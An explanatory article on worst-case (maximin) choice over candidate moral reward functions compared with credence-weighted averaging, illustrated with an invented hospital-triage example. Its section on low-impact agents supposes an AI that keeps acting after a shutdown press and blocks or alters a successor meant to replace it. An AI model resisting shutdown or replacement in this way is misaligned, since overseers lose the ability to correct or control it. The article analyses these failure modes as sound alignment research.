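# Worst-case optimization over candidate ethical reward functions

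## Moral theories as reward functions

Worst-case optimization over candidate ethical reward functions is a method for choosing how an AI system should behave when nobody knows which moral theory is right. The designers write each plausible theory as a reward function, a rule that scores each state or action so that the system can seek a high total. They then choose the behaviour whose lowest total under any of the theories is highest. The usual alternative is to average the theories, giving more weight to the more likely ones. Other rules guard only against the worst few per cent of the probability distribution, or measure how far a behaviour falls short of the best possible under each theory. Researchers have mostly tried these rules on robots and in simulations whose rewards have no moral content, so the evidence for using them in ethics is largely indirect.

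This matters only if the moral uncertainty is real and likely to last. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give three reasons to think it is. Ethics is hard, and a mistake about a single consideration can overturn a whole view. Intelligent, well-read people disagree about it. People are also overconfident in almost every subject where psychologists can check them. In the research the book reviews, participants who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can check moral beliefs directly in this way, so the last reason is an extrapolation, though a fair one.

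Learning more facts does not necessarily resolve moral uncertainty. In one of the book's examples, Alice has £20, which would buy her a restaurant meal or four bed nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knew everything about the nets, she would have to decide what to do with the money without knowing whether she is obliged to buy them, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

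Software can be in Alice's position too. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* points to decision-support systems in medicine rather than the familiar puzzles about self-driving cars, which it considers too rare to matter much. A system that helps allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money trades one person's length of life against another's quality of life, whether or not its designers wrote the trade-off down. The paper also draws on results in population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy a short list of principles that most people find compelling. If that is right, no amount of careful thought will resolve all the disagreement between theories.

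### Policies, rewards and return

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly. It has a set of states and a set of actions. In a hospital system, a state might consist of who is waiting, how ill they are, and which beds are free, and an action might be choosing whom to treat next. The model also includes probabilities for the starting state and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The reward function *r* assigns a number r(s, a) to taking action *a* in state *s*. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, possibly at random.

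Policies differ in their return, the total reward that the agent can expect over time. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards so that the total stays finite:

return = expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

This sum runs over time steps. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, regroups it by state and action. Take one pair, say "intensive care is full" and "send the next patient elsewhere". Add the probability that the policy is in that state and takes that action at step 0, then γ times the same probability at step 1, then γ² times the probability at step 2, and so on. The result, u(s, a), is the discounted visitation frequency of the pair, and the return becomes

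return = Σ u(s, a)·r(s, a), summed over all pairs of state and action.

That is a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. With γ = 0.99, any policy's frequencies add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so one can read u(s, a) as roughly the number of steps in a hundred that the policy spends on that pair.

Writing it this way separates the facts from the values. The frequencies depend on the policy and on how the world responds to it, while the rewards depend only on the standard of value. An engineer can judge one policy by five moral theories by computing the frequencies once and taking five dot products.

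A list of frequencies is possible only if the discounted time in each state equals the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow into it. Every non-negative list that meets this condition belongs to some policy, and dividing the frequency of each action in a state by the state's total gives that policy. The search for a policy thus becomes a search over a polytope (a region with flat sides), which is much easier.

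In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) extend the same dot product by writing the reward itself as a weighted sum of features of the situation. Their examples are a self-driving car and a vacuuming robot, but this form suits ethics rather well, because two theories may agree that deaths and overridden refusals both count and differ only in the weights.

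### From a theory to a reward function

MacAskill and colleagues use "choiceworthiness" to mean the strength of the reasons a theory gives for an option. A choiceworthiness function expresses this strength as a number, with higher numbers for better options. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, apply the idea to Markov decision processes. They replace the single reward function with a choiceworthiness function Wᵢ(s, a, s′) for each theory *i*, which scores taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s′*. Each theory also has a credence Cᵢ, the probability that the agent or its designer gives to that theory being right. The credences add up to one.

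The philosophical literature tends to treat options as whole courses of events, whereas a learning agent picks small actions one at a time, and most of these (a step to the left, say) matter morally only because of what they lead to. To handle this mismatch, Ecoffet and Lehman add up each theory's scores over time, exactly as one adds up rewards to get a return.

Given scores and credences, the obvious summary of an option is its expected choiceworthiness, the average of the theories' scores for it, weighted by credence. In a Markov decision process this amounts to training the agent on the combined reward

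R(s, a, s′) = Σ Cᵢ·Wᵢ(s, a, s′).

Return is linear in the rewards, so if the theories share a discount factor, averaging their reward functions and then evaluating a policy gives the same result as evaluating the policy under each theory and then averaging the returns.

Ecoffet and Lehman's test cases are small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent pushes a large man onto the track to stop it or diverts it towards two people. Their utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, so pushing scores −1, diverting −2 and doing nothing −X. Their deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing as worse than diverting, so the scores are −4, −1 and 0. If X is 5 and credence is split evenly between the theories, the average scores are −2.5 for pushing, −1.5 for diverting and −2.5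 for doing nothing. Diverting has the highest average, although neither theory ranks it first.

One assumption behind treating moral theories as reward functions is that a theory's judgements fit on a numerical scale. Some theories seem only to rank options, or only to forbid some of them. Ecoffet and Lehman answer that a ranking can often be converted into scores, for instance by the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by position. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, are less willing to convert. They point out that if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, then ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people believe. Their version of the decision process treats utilities as one of several kinds of moral information, and it can record a duty simply as kept or broken. This is closer to how many people think about duties, but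 it gives up the common numerical scale that the rules for combining reward functions depend on.

The other assumption is that points on one theory's scale can be compared with points on another's. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this holds for theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology, and they develop voting schemes that don't require it. The hospital example below stipulates a common scale.

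Even when a moral theory has a natural numerical form, someone has to design the reward function. *MoralReason* (2025) trains language-model agents with rewards for utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning, and computes these rewards partly from keywords in the model's reasoning. The paper acknowledges that this may miss moral nuance. An agent trained this way pursues its designers' version of deontology, including any omissions.

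Experience also does not identify the right reward function in any simple way. Grand-Clément gives a toy problem with one state and two actions, where either the first action always gives a reward of 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. An agent that could see its first reward would know which case it was in and could get 1 at every later step. Agents cannot observe moral scores in this way. A hospital's AI can observe who received treatment and who died, but not whether welfare or rights was the correct standard for judging it. Ecoffet and Lehman keep credences fixed for this sort of agent, set by the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected, and leave to future research how an agent might revise them.

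### The hospital example

Suppose an AI system runs admissions for a network of hospitals and has a new triage scheme, which ranks patients for scarce beds and scans. It can roll the scheme out fully, roll it out in a limited form, or wait. The system considers three candidate objectives, which are reward functions that might be the right one, and together they form its candidate set. The first expresses a theory on which only total welfare matters, the second a theory that gives priority to the worst off, and the third a theory of patients' rights. The numbers in this example are invented.

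| Theory | Credence | Full rollout | Limited rollout | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Welfare | 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2. Priority to the worst off | 0.3 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Patients' rights | 0.1 | −40 | −1 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0 |

Each of the three options is a policy, and each score is the return of that policy under one theory. The −40 could arise if the rights theory gives a reward of −1 for each step in which the system overrides a patient's refusal, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the discounted weights of all steps sum to 100. A full rollout has a return of −40 if the steps spent overriding refusals make up 40 of that total, and a limited rollout has a return of −1 if they make up 1. Waiting scores 0 under every theory because it is the baseline for measuring gains and losses, though some theories might otherwise give it a different score.

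The expected choiceworthiness of full rollout is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × (−40) = 4.4. For limited rollout it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × (−1) = 4.1. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness therefore chooses full rollout, even though it gives a one-in-ten chance that this gravely violates patients' rights.

Full rollout scores only slightly higher than limited rollout. Moving from limited to full rollout gains 5 points under the first theory and 4 under the second, but loses 39 under the third. Weighted by credence, the gains total 4.2 points and the loss is 3.9. If the credence in patients' rights rose from 10% to about 10.7%, and the other two credences kept their proportions, limited rollout would score higher. Few people could defend a moral credence to within one percentage point. People disagree about whether that is a reason to stop averaging or only a reason to set the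 credences carefully.

### Theories, people and the world

"Worst case" has at least three meanings in this area, and the hospital example helps to keep them apart.

The worst case here means the least favourable theory. The patients, the beds and the scheme's effects stay the same, and only the theory used to judge them varies. For full rollout, the worst case is theory 3, at −40.

A second sense concerns people. The political philosopher John Rawls is the best-known source of the idea that a society should arrange its inequalities to benefit whoever is worst off, and machine learning has a similar idea. MaxMin-RLHF, a method for training language models on human preferences, learns a separate reward function for each group of people and then trains the model to maximize the reward of the group with the lowest reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) builds on this method. The formula looks just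 like a worst case over theories, which is probably why the two are so easy to confuse. But concern for the worst-off patient is itself a moral theory, the second in the table, and its score for full rollout is 8. The sickest patients might gain a great deal from a scheme that scores −40 on patients' rights.

The distinction between guarding against the worst theory and protecting a group is somewhat less clear when credences represent shares of a population, as in Szabo and Modgil's *Accounting for Context* (2026). A credence of 0.1 in patients' rights then means that a tenth of the population holds that theory, so guarding against the worst theory does protect a group. But it protects the group's moral judgement rather than its welfare, since the people who believe most firmly in patients' rights may never be patients themselves.

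The third sense, from robust control, concerns how the world behaves. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a large literature in which the agent knows its reward function but knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set. The hospital, for example, might not know how fast untreated patients deteriorate, and so plan for the fastest plausible rate.

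The mathematics also differs, because return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, which affect how often each state is visited. If a patient recovers only after two uncertain steps, with probabilities p and q, the return contains the product p·q, and longer chains bring longer products. To keep the problem solvable when transitions are uncertain, researchers usually assume that the uncertainty in one state is independent of the uncertainty in the others, a condition called rectangularity. Grand-Clément shows that a worst case over rewards doesn't need this assumption, and Brown and colleagues make the same point about their own method. Results from robust control therefore don't automatically apply to moral uncertainty, and the moral problem is easier to compute in this respect.

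An agent can face both kinds of uncertainty together. Szabo and Modgil imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, with time to deal with only one of two rooms. One holds an unconscious patient and the other a stock of insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts. How long it will last is a factual question, which the robot may well forecast badly because it is short of time and computing power. Even a perfect forecast would not settle which moral theory is right, and so whether the person in immediate danger comes first however long the blockade lasts. The triage example holds the facts fixed, so any difference between the scores for an option comes from the theories alone.

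## The case for maximising the worst case

Maximin is the rule that picks the policy whose lowest score across the candidate set is highest. If Vᵢ(π) stands for the return of policy π under candidate objective *i*, the rule looks for the policy that attains

max over π of [ min over i of Vᵢ(π) ].

In the hospital example, the lowest score is −40 for full rollout, −1 for limited rollout and 0 for waiting, so the system waits. Choosing at random between the options doesn't help, because any chance of a rollout pushes the patients' rights score below zero. The system doesn't use credences, so it would wait even if it gave the rights theory a one-in-a-million chance of being correct.

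This verdict looks timid, because limited rollout does a fair amount of good under two theories and loses a single point under the third. The case for accepting the verdict anyway starts with the credences that averaging needs.

### Why guard against the harshest theory

Averaging requires someone to choose the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A designer's own beliefs and a survey of patients will give different numbers, and there is no agreed procedure for choosing between them. Small changes can reverse what averaging recommends, so a hospital company that wants full rollout only has to argue that the 0.1 should be slightly lower. Maximin needs only the list of theories and their scores, not probabilities. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, justify optimizing for the worst case on the ground that the agent does not know the true weights.

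A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. One designer may assign 0.1 to the rights theory after years of study and another after a minute's thought, and averaging leads both to the same decision.

Another argument for maximin is that some mistakes are irreversible. If the system operates on people who refused surgery, and its owners conclude a year later that the rights theory was correct, they cannot undo the operations. If the system waits, the benefit it passed up may still be available next year. This is a good reason for caution, but a weaker one for maximin in particular. Some patients whom the scheme would have saved will die during the wait, and those deaths are irreversible too. Maximin also depends only on the size of a loss, so a score of −1 counts the same whether the harm lasts a day or for ever. The argument works where the outcomes with the lowest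 scores happen to be irreversible.

The strongest attraction, I think most supporters would agree, is the floor.

A maximin policy guarantees a minimum score, or floor, whichever candidate is right, and the guarantee also holds for blends of the candidates. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) assumes that the true reward function is an unknown weighted average of known ones, with non-negative weights that add up to one. An average cannot be lower than its lowest entry, so the true score cannot fall below the floor. If the right view turned out to be 70% welfare and 30% rights, limited rollout would score 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.2, which is above its floor of −1. Maximising the average gives no comparable guarantee, since full rollout averages 4.4 but none of the theories gives it that score.

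The guarantee covers only the candidate reward functions and blends of them. If the designers left out a correct theory, the chosen policy can score arbitrarily low under it.

### Maximin in statistics and economics

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the rule in the 1940s, before machine learning existed as a field. He suggested choosing the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest when nobody has grounds for assigning probabilities to the possible states of the world. Economists took up a related idea because of a puzzle about bets, which opens Hill's (2018) survey of the field, *Decision under Uncertainty*. One urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and a second holds them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is black or white. No single probability explains this, because a person who preferred the first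 urn for both colours would have to think that black and white each have less than an even chance in the second.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler answered in 1989 by giving the agent a set of probabilities instead of one. With their rule, maxmin expected utility, the agent calculates each option's expected utility under every probability in the set and ranks the options by their lowest result. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of drawing black from the second urn is between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet on either colour from that urn is then worth 0.3 at worst, compared with 0.5 for a bet on either colour from the first urn.

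The probabilities in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule concern facts, but the rule also applies to moral theories if one treats "which theory is right" as the unknown state of the world. Maximin over candidate objectives is then the same rule with the widest possible set of probability distributions, which contains every way of dividing credence among the theories, including certainty in the harshest one.

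The rule is hardest to defend when the set is widest. If an agent allows any chance of black in the second urn from 0 to 1, a bet on black from that urn has a worst-case value of zero. As Hill points out, the agent should then prefer to bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones, which most people would call extreme.

A narrower set of credences gives a milder rule and changes the answer in the hospital case. Suppose the designers agree only that the credence in patients' rights lies between 5% and 15%, with the other two theories sharing the rest two to one. The lowest average is about 1.9 for full rollout (at the 15% end), about 3.8 for limited rollout and 0 for waiting, so the rule picks limited rollout. The result is the same for any range whose upper end lies between about 10.7% and 82%. Anyone who distrusts exact credences but accepts rough ones therefore has a reason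 to abandon plain averaging, but hardly any reason to adopt maximin.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which patterns of preference their rule produces. The rule ranks all options consistently but violates the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two options should not depend on the cases where they yield the same outcome. It replaces that principle with a preference for hedging. If two bets are equally good, the agent is at least as happy with half the prize whenever either would win. This seems sensible for a cautious agent, but Hill reports that people don't always share the preference. When there are ten possible colours instead of two, they tend to bet on the urn whose mix of colours is unknown.

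Another difficulty is that a set of credences doesn't separate how uncertain an agent is from how cautious it is. Hill describes a theorem that, if two agents have the same utilities, the one whose set contains the other's is more averse to uncertainty. A wide set can therefore come from ignorance or from a dislike of uncertainty, and we can't tell which from the agent's choices alone. This would be a problem for a hospital board that wanted ethicists to report how uncertain they are, but wanted to decide for itself how cautious to be.

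### Computing the policy

With three policies anyone can find the maximin choice by eye. A real triage system has far too many policies to list, and here the visitation frequencies u(s, a) become useful, because every candidate's score is a dot product with the same list of frequencies. Syed and colleagues turn the search into a linear program, a standard type of problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear. Without the demonstrator that they include, it reads:

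maximise B, subject to

- B ≤ Σ u(s, a)·rᵢ(s, a), for every candidate *i*;
- Σₐ u(s, a) = chance of starting in *s* + γ·(flow into *s*), for every state *s*;
- u(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action.

The last two lines restrict the frequencies to those that some policy can produce. The first line keeps the added variable B, the floor, at or below every candidate's score. The solver makes B as large as the constraints allow, and the resulting frequencies give the policy.

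A small change to the hospital example makes the program randomize instead of always waiting. Suppose the welfare theory scores waiting at −3, because untreated patients deteriorate, and everything else stays the same. The lowest scores are now −40, −1 and −3. A mixture of limited rollout and waiting does better than limited rollout, the best single option. If the system chooses limited rollout with probability q and otherwise waits, its score is 8q − 3 under the welfare theory and −q under the rights theory. The two are equal at q = 1/3, where both are −1/3, and no other policy has a higher lowest score.

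Randomising weakens the guarantee a little, because the floor of −1/3 is only an expected value. If the system chooses once for the whole network, the result is either limited rollout, which scores −1 under the rights theory, or waiting, which scores −3 under the welfare theory. If it chooses separately for each ward, the overall result should be closer to the expected value.

Syed and Schapire reach the same policy by way of a repeated game between the agent and an adversary who picks the objective:

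1. The adversary starts with equal weights on all the candidates.
2. The agent finds the best policy for the weighted average of the reward functions, which is an ordinary planning problem.
3. The agent works out how that policy scores under each candidate.
4. The adversary shifts weight towards the candidates under which the policy did badly, and the next round begins.

After the last round, the agent randomly picks a policy from one of the rounds and follows it from then on. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 triples it. It grows much faster with the agent's planning horizon. With three candidates, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem guarantees that about 49,000 rounds are enough to come within 3 points of the best floor, though a solver may need far fewer.

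The linear program avoids the rounds, and in Syed and colleagues' experiments it ran up to a hundred times faster than the game-based algorithm. They also showed how to replace the random choice among policies with a single policy that scores the same as that choice under each candidate, by averaging the policies' visitation frequencies and computing the single policy from the average. Their tests used grid worlds, and Syed and Schapire's earlier tests used a toy car-driving game. These tests show that the computation works, but not whether the rule suits moral theories.

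Both methods were built to learn from a demonstrator. The agent maximises its smallest gain over the demonstrator's score across the candidate reward functions. This maximum can't be negative, because the agent can always copy the demonstrator.

### The weights that the rule selects

The game has a consequence that matters for the whole argument about credences. For any policy, the lowest score across the candidates equals the lowest weighted average that an adversary could produce, since the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the lowest score. Maximin therefore solves

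max over π of [ min over w of Σ wᵢ·Vᵢ(π) ],

where the weights *w* are not negative and add up to one. The average is linear in the weights and linear in the visitation frequencies. Under those conditions John von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the two operations to change places:

max over π of [ min over w of Σ wᵢ·Vᵢ(π) ] = min over w of [ max over π of Σ wᵢ·Vᵢ(π) ].

Let v\* be this common value, and let w\* be the weights that attain the minimum on the right. These are the least favourable weights, under which the best policy's average score is lowest. That score is v\*, so no policy averages more than v\* under w\*. The maximin policy scores at least v\* under every candidate, so its average under w\* is exactly v\*, which makes it a best policy for those weights.

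In any fixed problem, then, an agent that follows maximin behaves like one that averages over the theories, but with weights determined by the problem instead of its credences. In the version where waiting loses 3 points of welfare, the least favourable weights are 1/9 on welfare, 0 on priority to the worst off and 8/9 on patients' rights. With these weights, limited rollout and waiting both average −1/3, and full rollout does far worse. Priority to the worst off gets no weight, despite its credence of 0.3, because the chosen policy already scores above its worst-case score under that theory. In the original example, several sets of weights would justify waiting, but all of them put at least 80% on patients' rights, where the designers had put 10%.

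The weights also depend on the available options. Suppose engineers add a reliable opt-out to the scheme, and this version scores 4, 3 and 0. The best floor rises to 0, and the least favourable weights move entirely to patients' rights. The new feature has raised the implied weight on that moral theory from 8/9 to 1, although nobody has learned anything about ethics.

Supporters can fairly reply that these weights are a by-product of wanting a guarantee and were never meant as beliefs. But maximin still weights the theories, so doing without credences does not make it neutral between them.

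### Learning, and limiting an agent's impact

Maximin so far takes the agent's information as given. Researchers in AI safety have looked at what happens when the agent can learn which objective is right, in the course of proposing the rule as a way to build AI systems that change the world as little as possible. Their toy example has two candidate objectives and three outcomes:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
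|---|---|---|---|
| Objective 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Objective 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

An agent with no further information picks C, which guarantees 3. Suppose instead that it will first receive a signal that points to the right objective 75% of the time. It can commit to choosing A if the signal points to objective 1 and B if it points to objective 2. Whichever objective is right, this policy has an expected score of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, so a maximin agent prefers it to C. The agent learns from the signal without assigning a probability to either objective. It needs to know only how reliable the signal is, and the policy beats C whenever that reliability is above 60%.

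Such a signal is hard to find for moral theories. It would have to be something like a panel's judgement, and someone would have to estimate how often panels are right about ethics, which raises many of the same problems as assigning credences.

The guarantee also depends on when the agent applies maximin. Before the signal arrives, following it has an expected score of 3.75 under either objective. Suppose the signal then points to objective 1 and the agent applies maximin again. A scores 5 under objective 1 and 0 under objective 2, while C still scores 3 under both. The agent has no probabilities to update, so it cannot treat objective 2 as less likely, and it goes back to C. Critics of rules like Gilboa and Schmeidler's often point to this kind of conflict between a plan and a later choice. Hill calls such arguments the main battleground between defenders and critics of ordinary expected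 utility.

The low-impact proposal faces a practical form of the problem. It calls for the agent to reason from everything its designers know. Otherwise the agent might sacrifice one objective in the actual world and make up for it in a merely possible one, keeping both averages high. But the more information the designers build in at the start, the less the agent can learn about the objective from later observations, and the proposal doesn't resolve this conflict.

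To keep impact low, the designers score the expected status quo at zero under every objective, so that the agent acts only if no candidate expects to lose. Such an agent has little reason to do anything useful. In the original hospital example, the scheme with the opt-out scores 4, 3 and 0, and waiting scores 0 under every theory. Both have a floor of 0, and maximin is indifferent between them. The proposal therefore adds a small term for a working objective U, the task that people want done:

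choose the π that maximises ε·U(π) + min over i of Vᵢ(π).

If the working objective is welfare and ε is 0.1, the opt-out scheme now scores 0.4, waiting 0, limited rollout −0.5 and full rollout −39, so the system installs the opt-out scheme. Because waiting is always available and scores 0, the chosen policy can lower any candidate's score by at most 0.1 points for each point it gains on the working objective.

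The designers also hoped that this agent would accept being switched off, which is part of corrigibility. *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015) explains corrigibility as making sure that an agent with the wrong goals doesn't try to prevent people from changing them. If people are more likely to press the shutdown button when the working objective is wrong, then what happens after a press counts for less in the first term, and the agent becomes more cautious, but it may not stop. By then it may have lowered some candidate's score while pursuing its task, and repairing the damage may be the best way to raise the lowest score. A triage system that had overridden refusals might respond to the button by starting a programme to make amends, even though its owners wanted it off.

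A mistaken objective in the set creates a further danger. People may notice the mistake and build a successor without that objective. If the agent foresees this and expects the successor to score badly on the mistaken objective, it has a reason to block or alter the successor. Defenders reply that the status quo, which scores zero, already includes people building new systems, so blocking the successor would lower the score on the successor's own objective and therefore the worst-case score. This reply works only if the successor's objective is in the agent's set. People probably most need to replace a system when its designers failed to think of the right objective, and the reply is weakest in those cases.

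Even without a successor, one objective can absorb the agent's effort. If patients' rights are much harder to improve than welfare, the agent puts its resources into rights until the scores are level. A soft minimum, which gives the lowest score the most weight but not all of it, would reduce this problem but protect the lowest score less strongly.

Later work on side effects mostly took a different approach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes methods that penalise an agent for losing the ability to reach certain states, or for greatly changing its ability to pursue various auxiliary reward functions. The hope is that an action with large effects on many of these reward functions would also have a large effect on the true objective.

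### Language models

Maximin has since been applied to language models, where the candidates are usually qualities of an answer. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies it while the model is writing. The model proposes 16 possible continuations, each 16 tokens (word fragments) long. For every objective, a separately trained predictor estimates how well the finished answer would score after each continuation. The system then computes the least favourable weights for the objectives, keeps the continuation with the highest weighted score and moves on to the next block. The underlying formula penalises departures from the original model's behaviour, which softens the maximin. One setting controls the degree of softening, ranging from nearly equal weights to almost all the weight on the worst-scoring objective.

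The main test used a model with two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower score of the original model's answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, the maximin system won 59.1% of the time and a version with equal weights won 57.6%. That gap is about the same size as the sampling error on each figure, if the judge saw all 1,024 test prompts. The advantage was larger when reward models did the scoring, up to 20% over the alternatives. The maximin system is slightly slower than comparable methods, at 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens against 3.14, but takes about ten times as long as the unmodified model, which takes 0.32.

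In another test, closer to ethics, Son and colleagues took the ten most frequent values, rights and duties from a dataset called ValuePrism, including autonomy, compassion and the right to life, and used a model's rating of each answer as the reward. Maximin is designed to raise the worst score, and its worst score was better than that of equal weights, the simplest form of averaging, however many objectives they included. Both methods' worst scores fell as the number of objectives grew, partly because adding an objective can lower the minimum but never raise it. The ratings measure only how far an answer appears to support a value, which falls well short of judging the system's actions by a moral theory. Still, ten values at once is more than most work on moral uncertainty has covered.

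## The case for averaging across theories

People who prefer averaging object first that maximin ignores how plausible each theory is. Suppose the designers of the hospital system cut their credence in patients' rights from 0.1 to 0.001 and split the rest two to one between the other two theories. Full rollout now has an expected choiceworthiness of 9.3, limited rollout 4.7 and waiting 0, but the system still waits under maximin. The hospitals would give up a scheme that does well under theories with 99.9% of the credence because of a theory that the designers are almost certain is false.

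The economist John Harsanyi made much the same complaint in 1975, when he reviewed Rawls's theory of justice. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that he would have to fly to. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is dying in a plane crash, so a person who followed maximin would have to stay in New York however safe flying became. Harsanyi thought nobody could sensibly live this way, and that people should weigh bad outcomes by how likely they are.

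We have crash statistics but no statistics on whether moral theories are true, which is a reason to use rough credences instead of exact ones. In the hospital example, rough credences already favoured limited rollout over waiting. To justify waiting, a supporter of maximin has to treat a very improbable theory the same as a likely one.

### Harsanyi's theorem with theories in place of people

Harsanyi also had a more formal argument, a theorem from 1955 about how a group should combine its members' preferences. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, a draft paper, apply it to a single agent by putting moral theories where Harsanyi had people. The theorem is about lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have stated probabilities, and it makes three assumptions:

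- Each theory's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational preference under risk.
- The agent's own ranking satisfies them too.
- If every theory ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the agent. This is a Pareto condition.

Of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, completeness requires a ranking of every pair of lotteries, and transitivity requires the ranking to contain no cycles. Under continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Under independence, if L is better than M, a gamble between L and a third lottery N is better than a gamble between M and N with the same probabilities.

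From these assumptions it follows that the agent ranks options by

U = c₀ + Σ cᵢ·uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the choiceworthiness function of theory *i* and no weight cᵢ is negative. The idea behind the proof is fairly simple. The axioms make U and every uᵢ linear in the probabilities, so mixing two lotteries half and half gives a score halfway between theirs. The Pareto condition means that two lotteries with the same scores under every theory must have the same U. A function that depends only on the theories' scores and respects mixtures in this way has to be a weighted sum of them, and a negative weight would break the Pareto condition.

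Maximin satisfies everything on the list except independence. The hospital example shows this failure if we set full rollout aside. Maximin then ranks waiting, whose lowest score is 0, above limited rollout, whose lowest score is −1. Now suppose there is an even chance that a court will order the hospitals to run a costly consent programme instead, whichever option the system has picked. The programme scores −6 for welfare, −5 for priority to the worst off and 3 for patients' rights.

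| Theory | Limited rollout unless the court intervenes | Wait unless the court intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | −0.5 | −3 |
| Priority to the worst off | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Patients' rights | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | −0.5 | −3 |

Limited rollout now ranks highest under maximin. But the system's choice matters only if the court does nothing, and then the hospitals face the original decision, where waiting ranks highest under maximin. An averager with the original credences prefers limited rollout in both cases, by 4.1 points without the court case and by half that with it.

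Supporters of maximin may reply that the reversal is a sensible hedge, but it would be one only if the hospitals got both policies. The consent programme is good for rights and bad for welfare, so it would pair well with a policy that has the opposite strengths. The hospitals get only one of the two, and the programme's respect for patients' rights helps no one if the court never orders the programme.

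The theorem requires one set of weights to fit all of an agent's choices, and maximin doesn't meet this requirement. It does maximise a weighted sum in each problem taken alone, with the least favourable weights, but Hänni and Popper point out that almost any single choice between two options fits some set of weights, as long as the theories disagree about it. An averager uses the same weights in every problem. Maximin behaves as if patients' rights had at least 80% of the weight in the original choice between waiting and limited rollout, and as if they had none when the court case is pending.

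The theorem puts few limits on what the weights should be. As Hänni and Popper note, an agent that follows only the theory it finds most plausible passes the test, with a weight of 1 on that theory and 0 on the rest. So would an agent that put all its weight on patients' rights and always waited. The theorem therefore rules out maximin but allows an agent to always obey the harshest theory in the hospital example. To show that the weights should be the agent's credences, an averager must also claim that an agent should treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts.

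Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, ultimately favor averaging, but they don't count a violation of independence as an objection in itself. Any rule that really differs from averaging has to break one of the axioms, so treating a violation as an objection would decide the question in advance. The court case is a stronger argument than the axiom alone because it shows what the violation looks like in practice.

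### Weights that learn

An agent that averages across theories can change their weights as it learns. The second half of Hänni and Popper's draft uses a 2018 theorem by Desai, Critch and Russell about agents that serve several parties with different beliefs. At each step, such an agent must maximise a weighted sum in which each party's initial weight is multiplied by the probability that party gave to what has happened since. Hänni and Popper treat moral intuition as a possibly faulty measuring instrument whose readings each theory predicts.

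In the hospital example, again with invented numbers, suppose an ethics panel considers a case in which doctors overrode a refusal and saved the patient, and its members feel strongly that this was wrong. That reaction had a probability of 0.9 under the rights theory and 0.3 under each of the other two. Multiplying the credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Full rollout now averages −3 and limited rollout 3.25, so the system switches to limited rollout.

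The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 are the weak point. A utilitarian can say that evolution or upbringing produced this reaction, so people would have it whether or not rights matter, and it isn't evidence either way. Hänni and Popper let the reliability of intuition vary from theory to theory, which is realistic but leaves much of the moral dispute inside the update rule.

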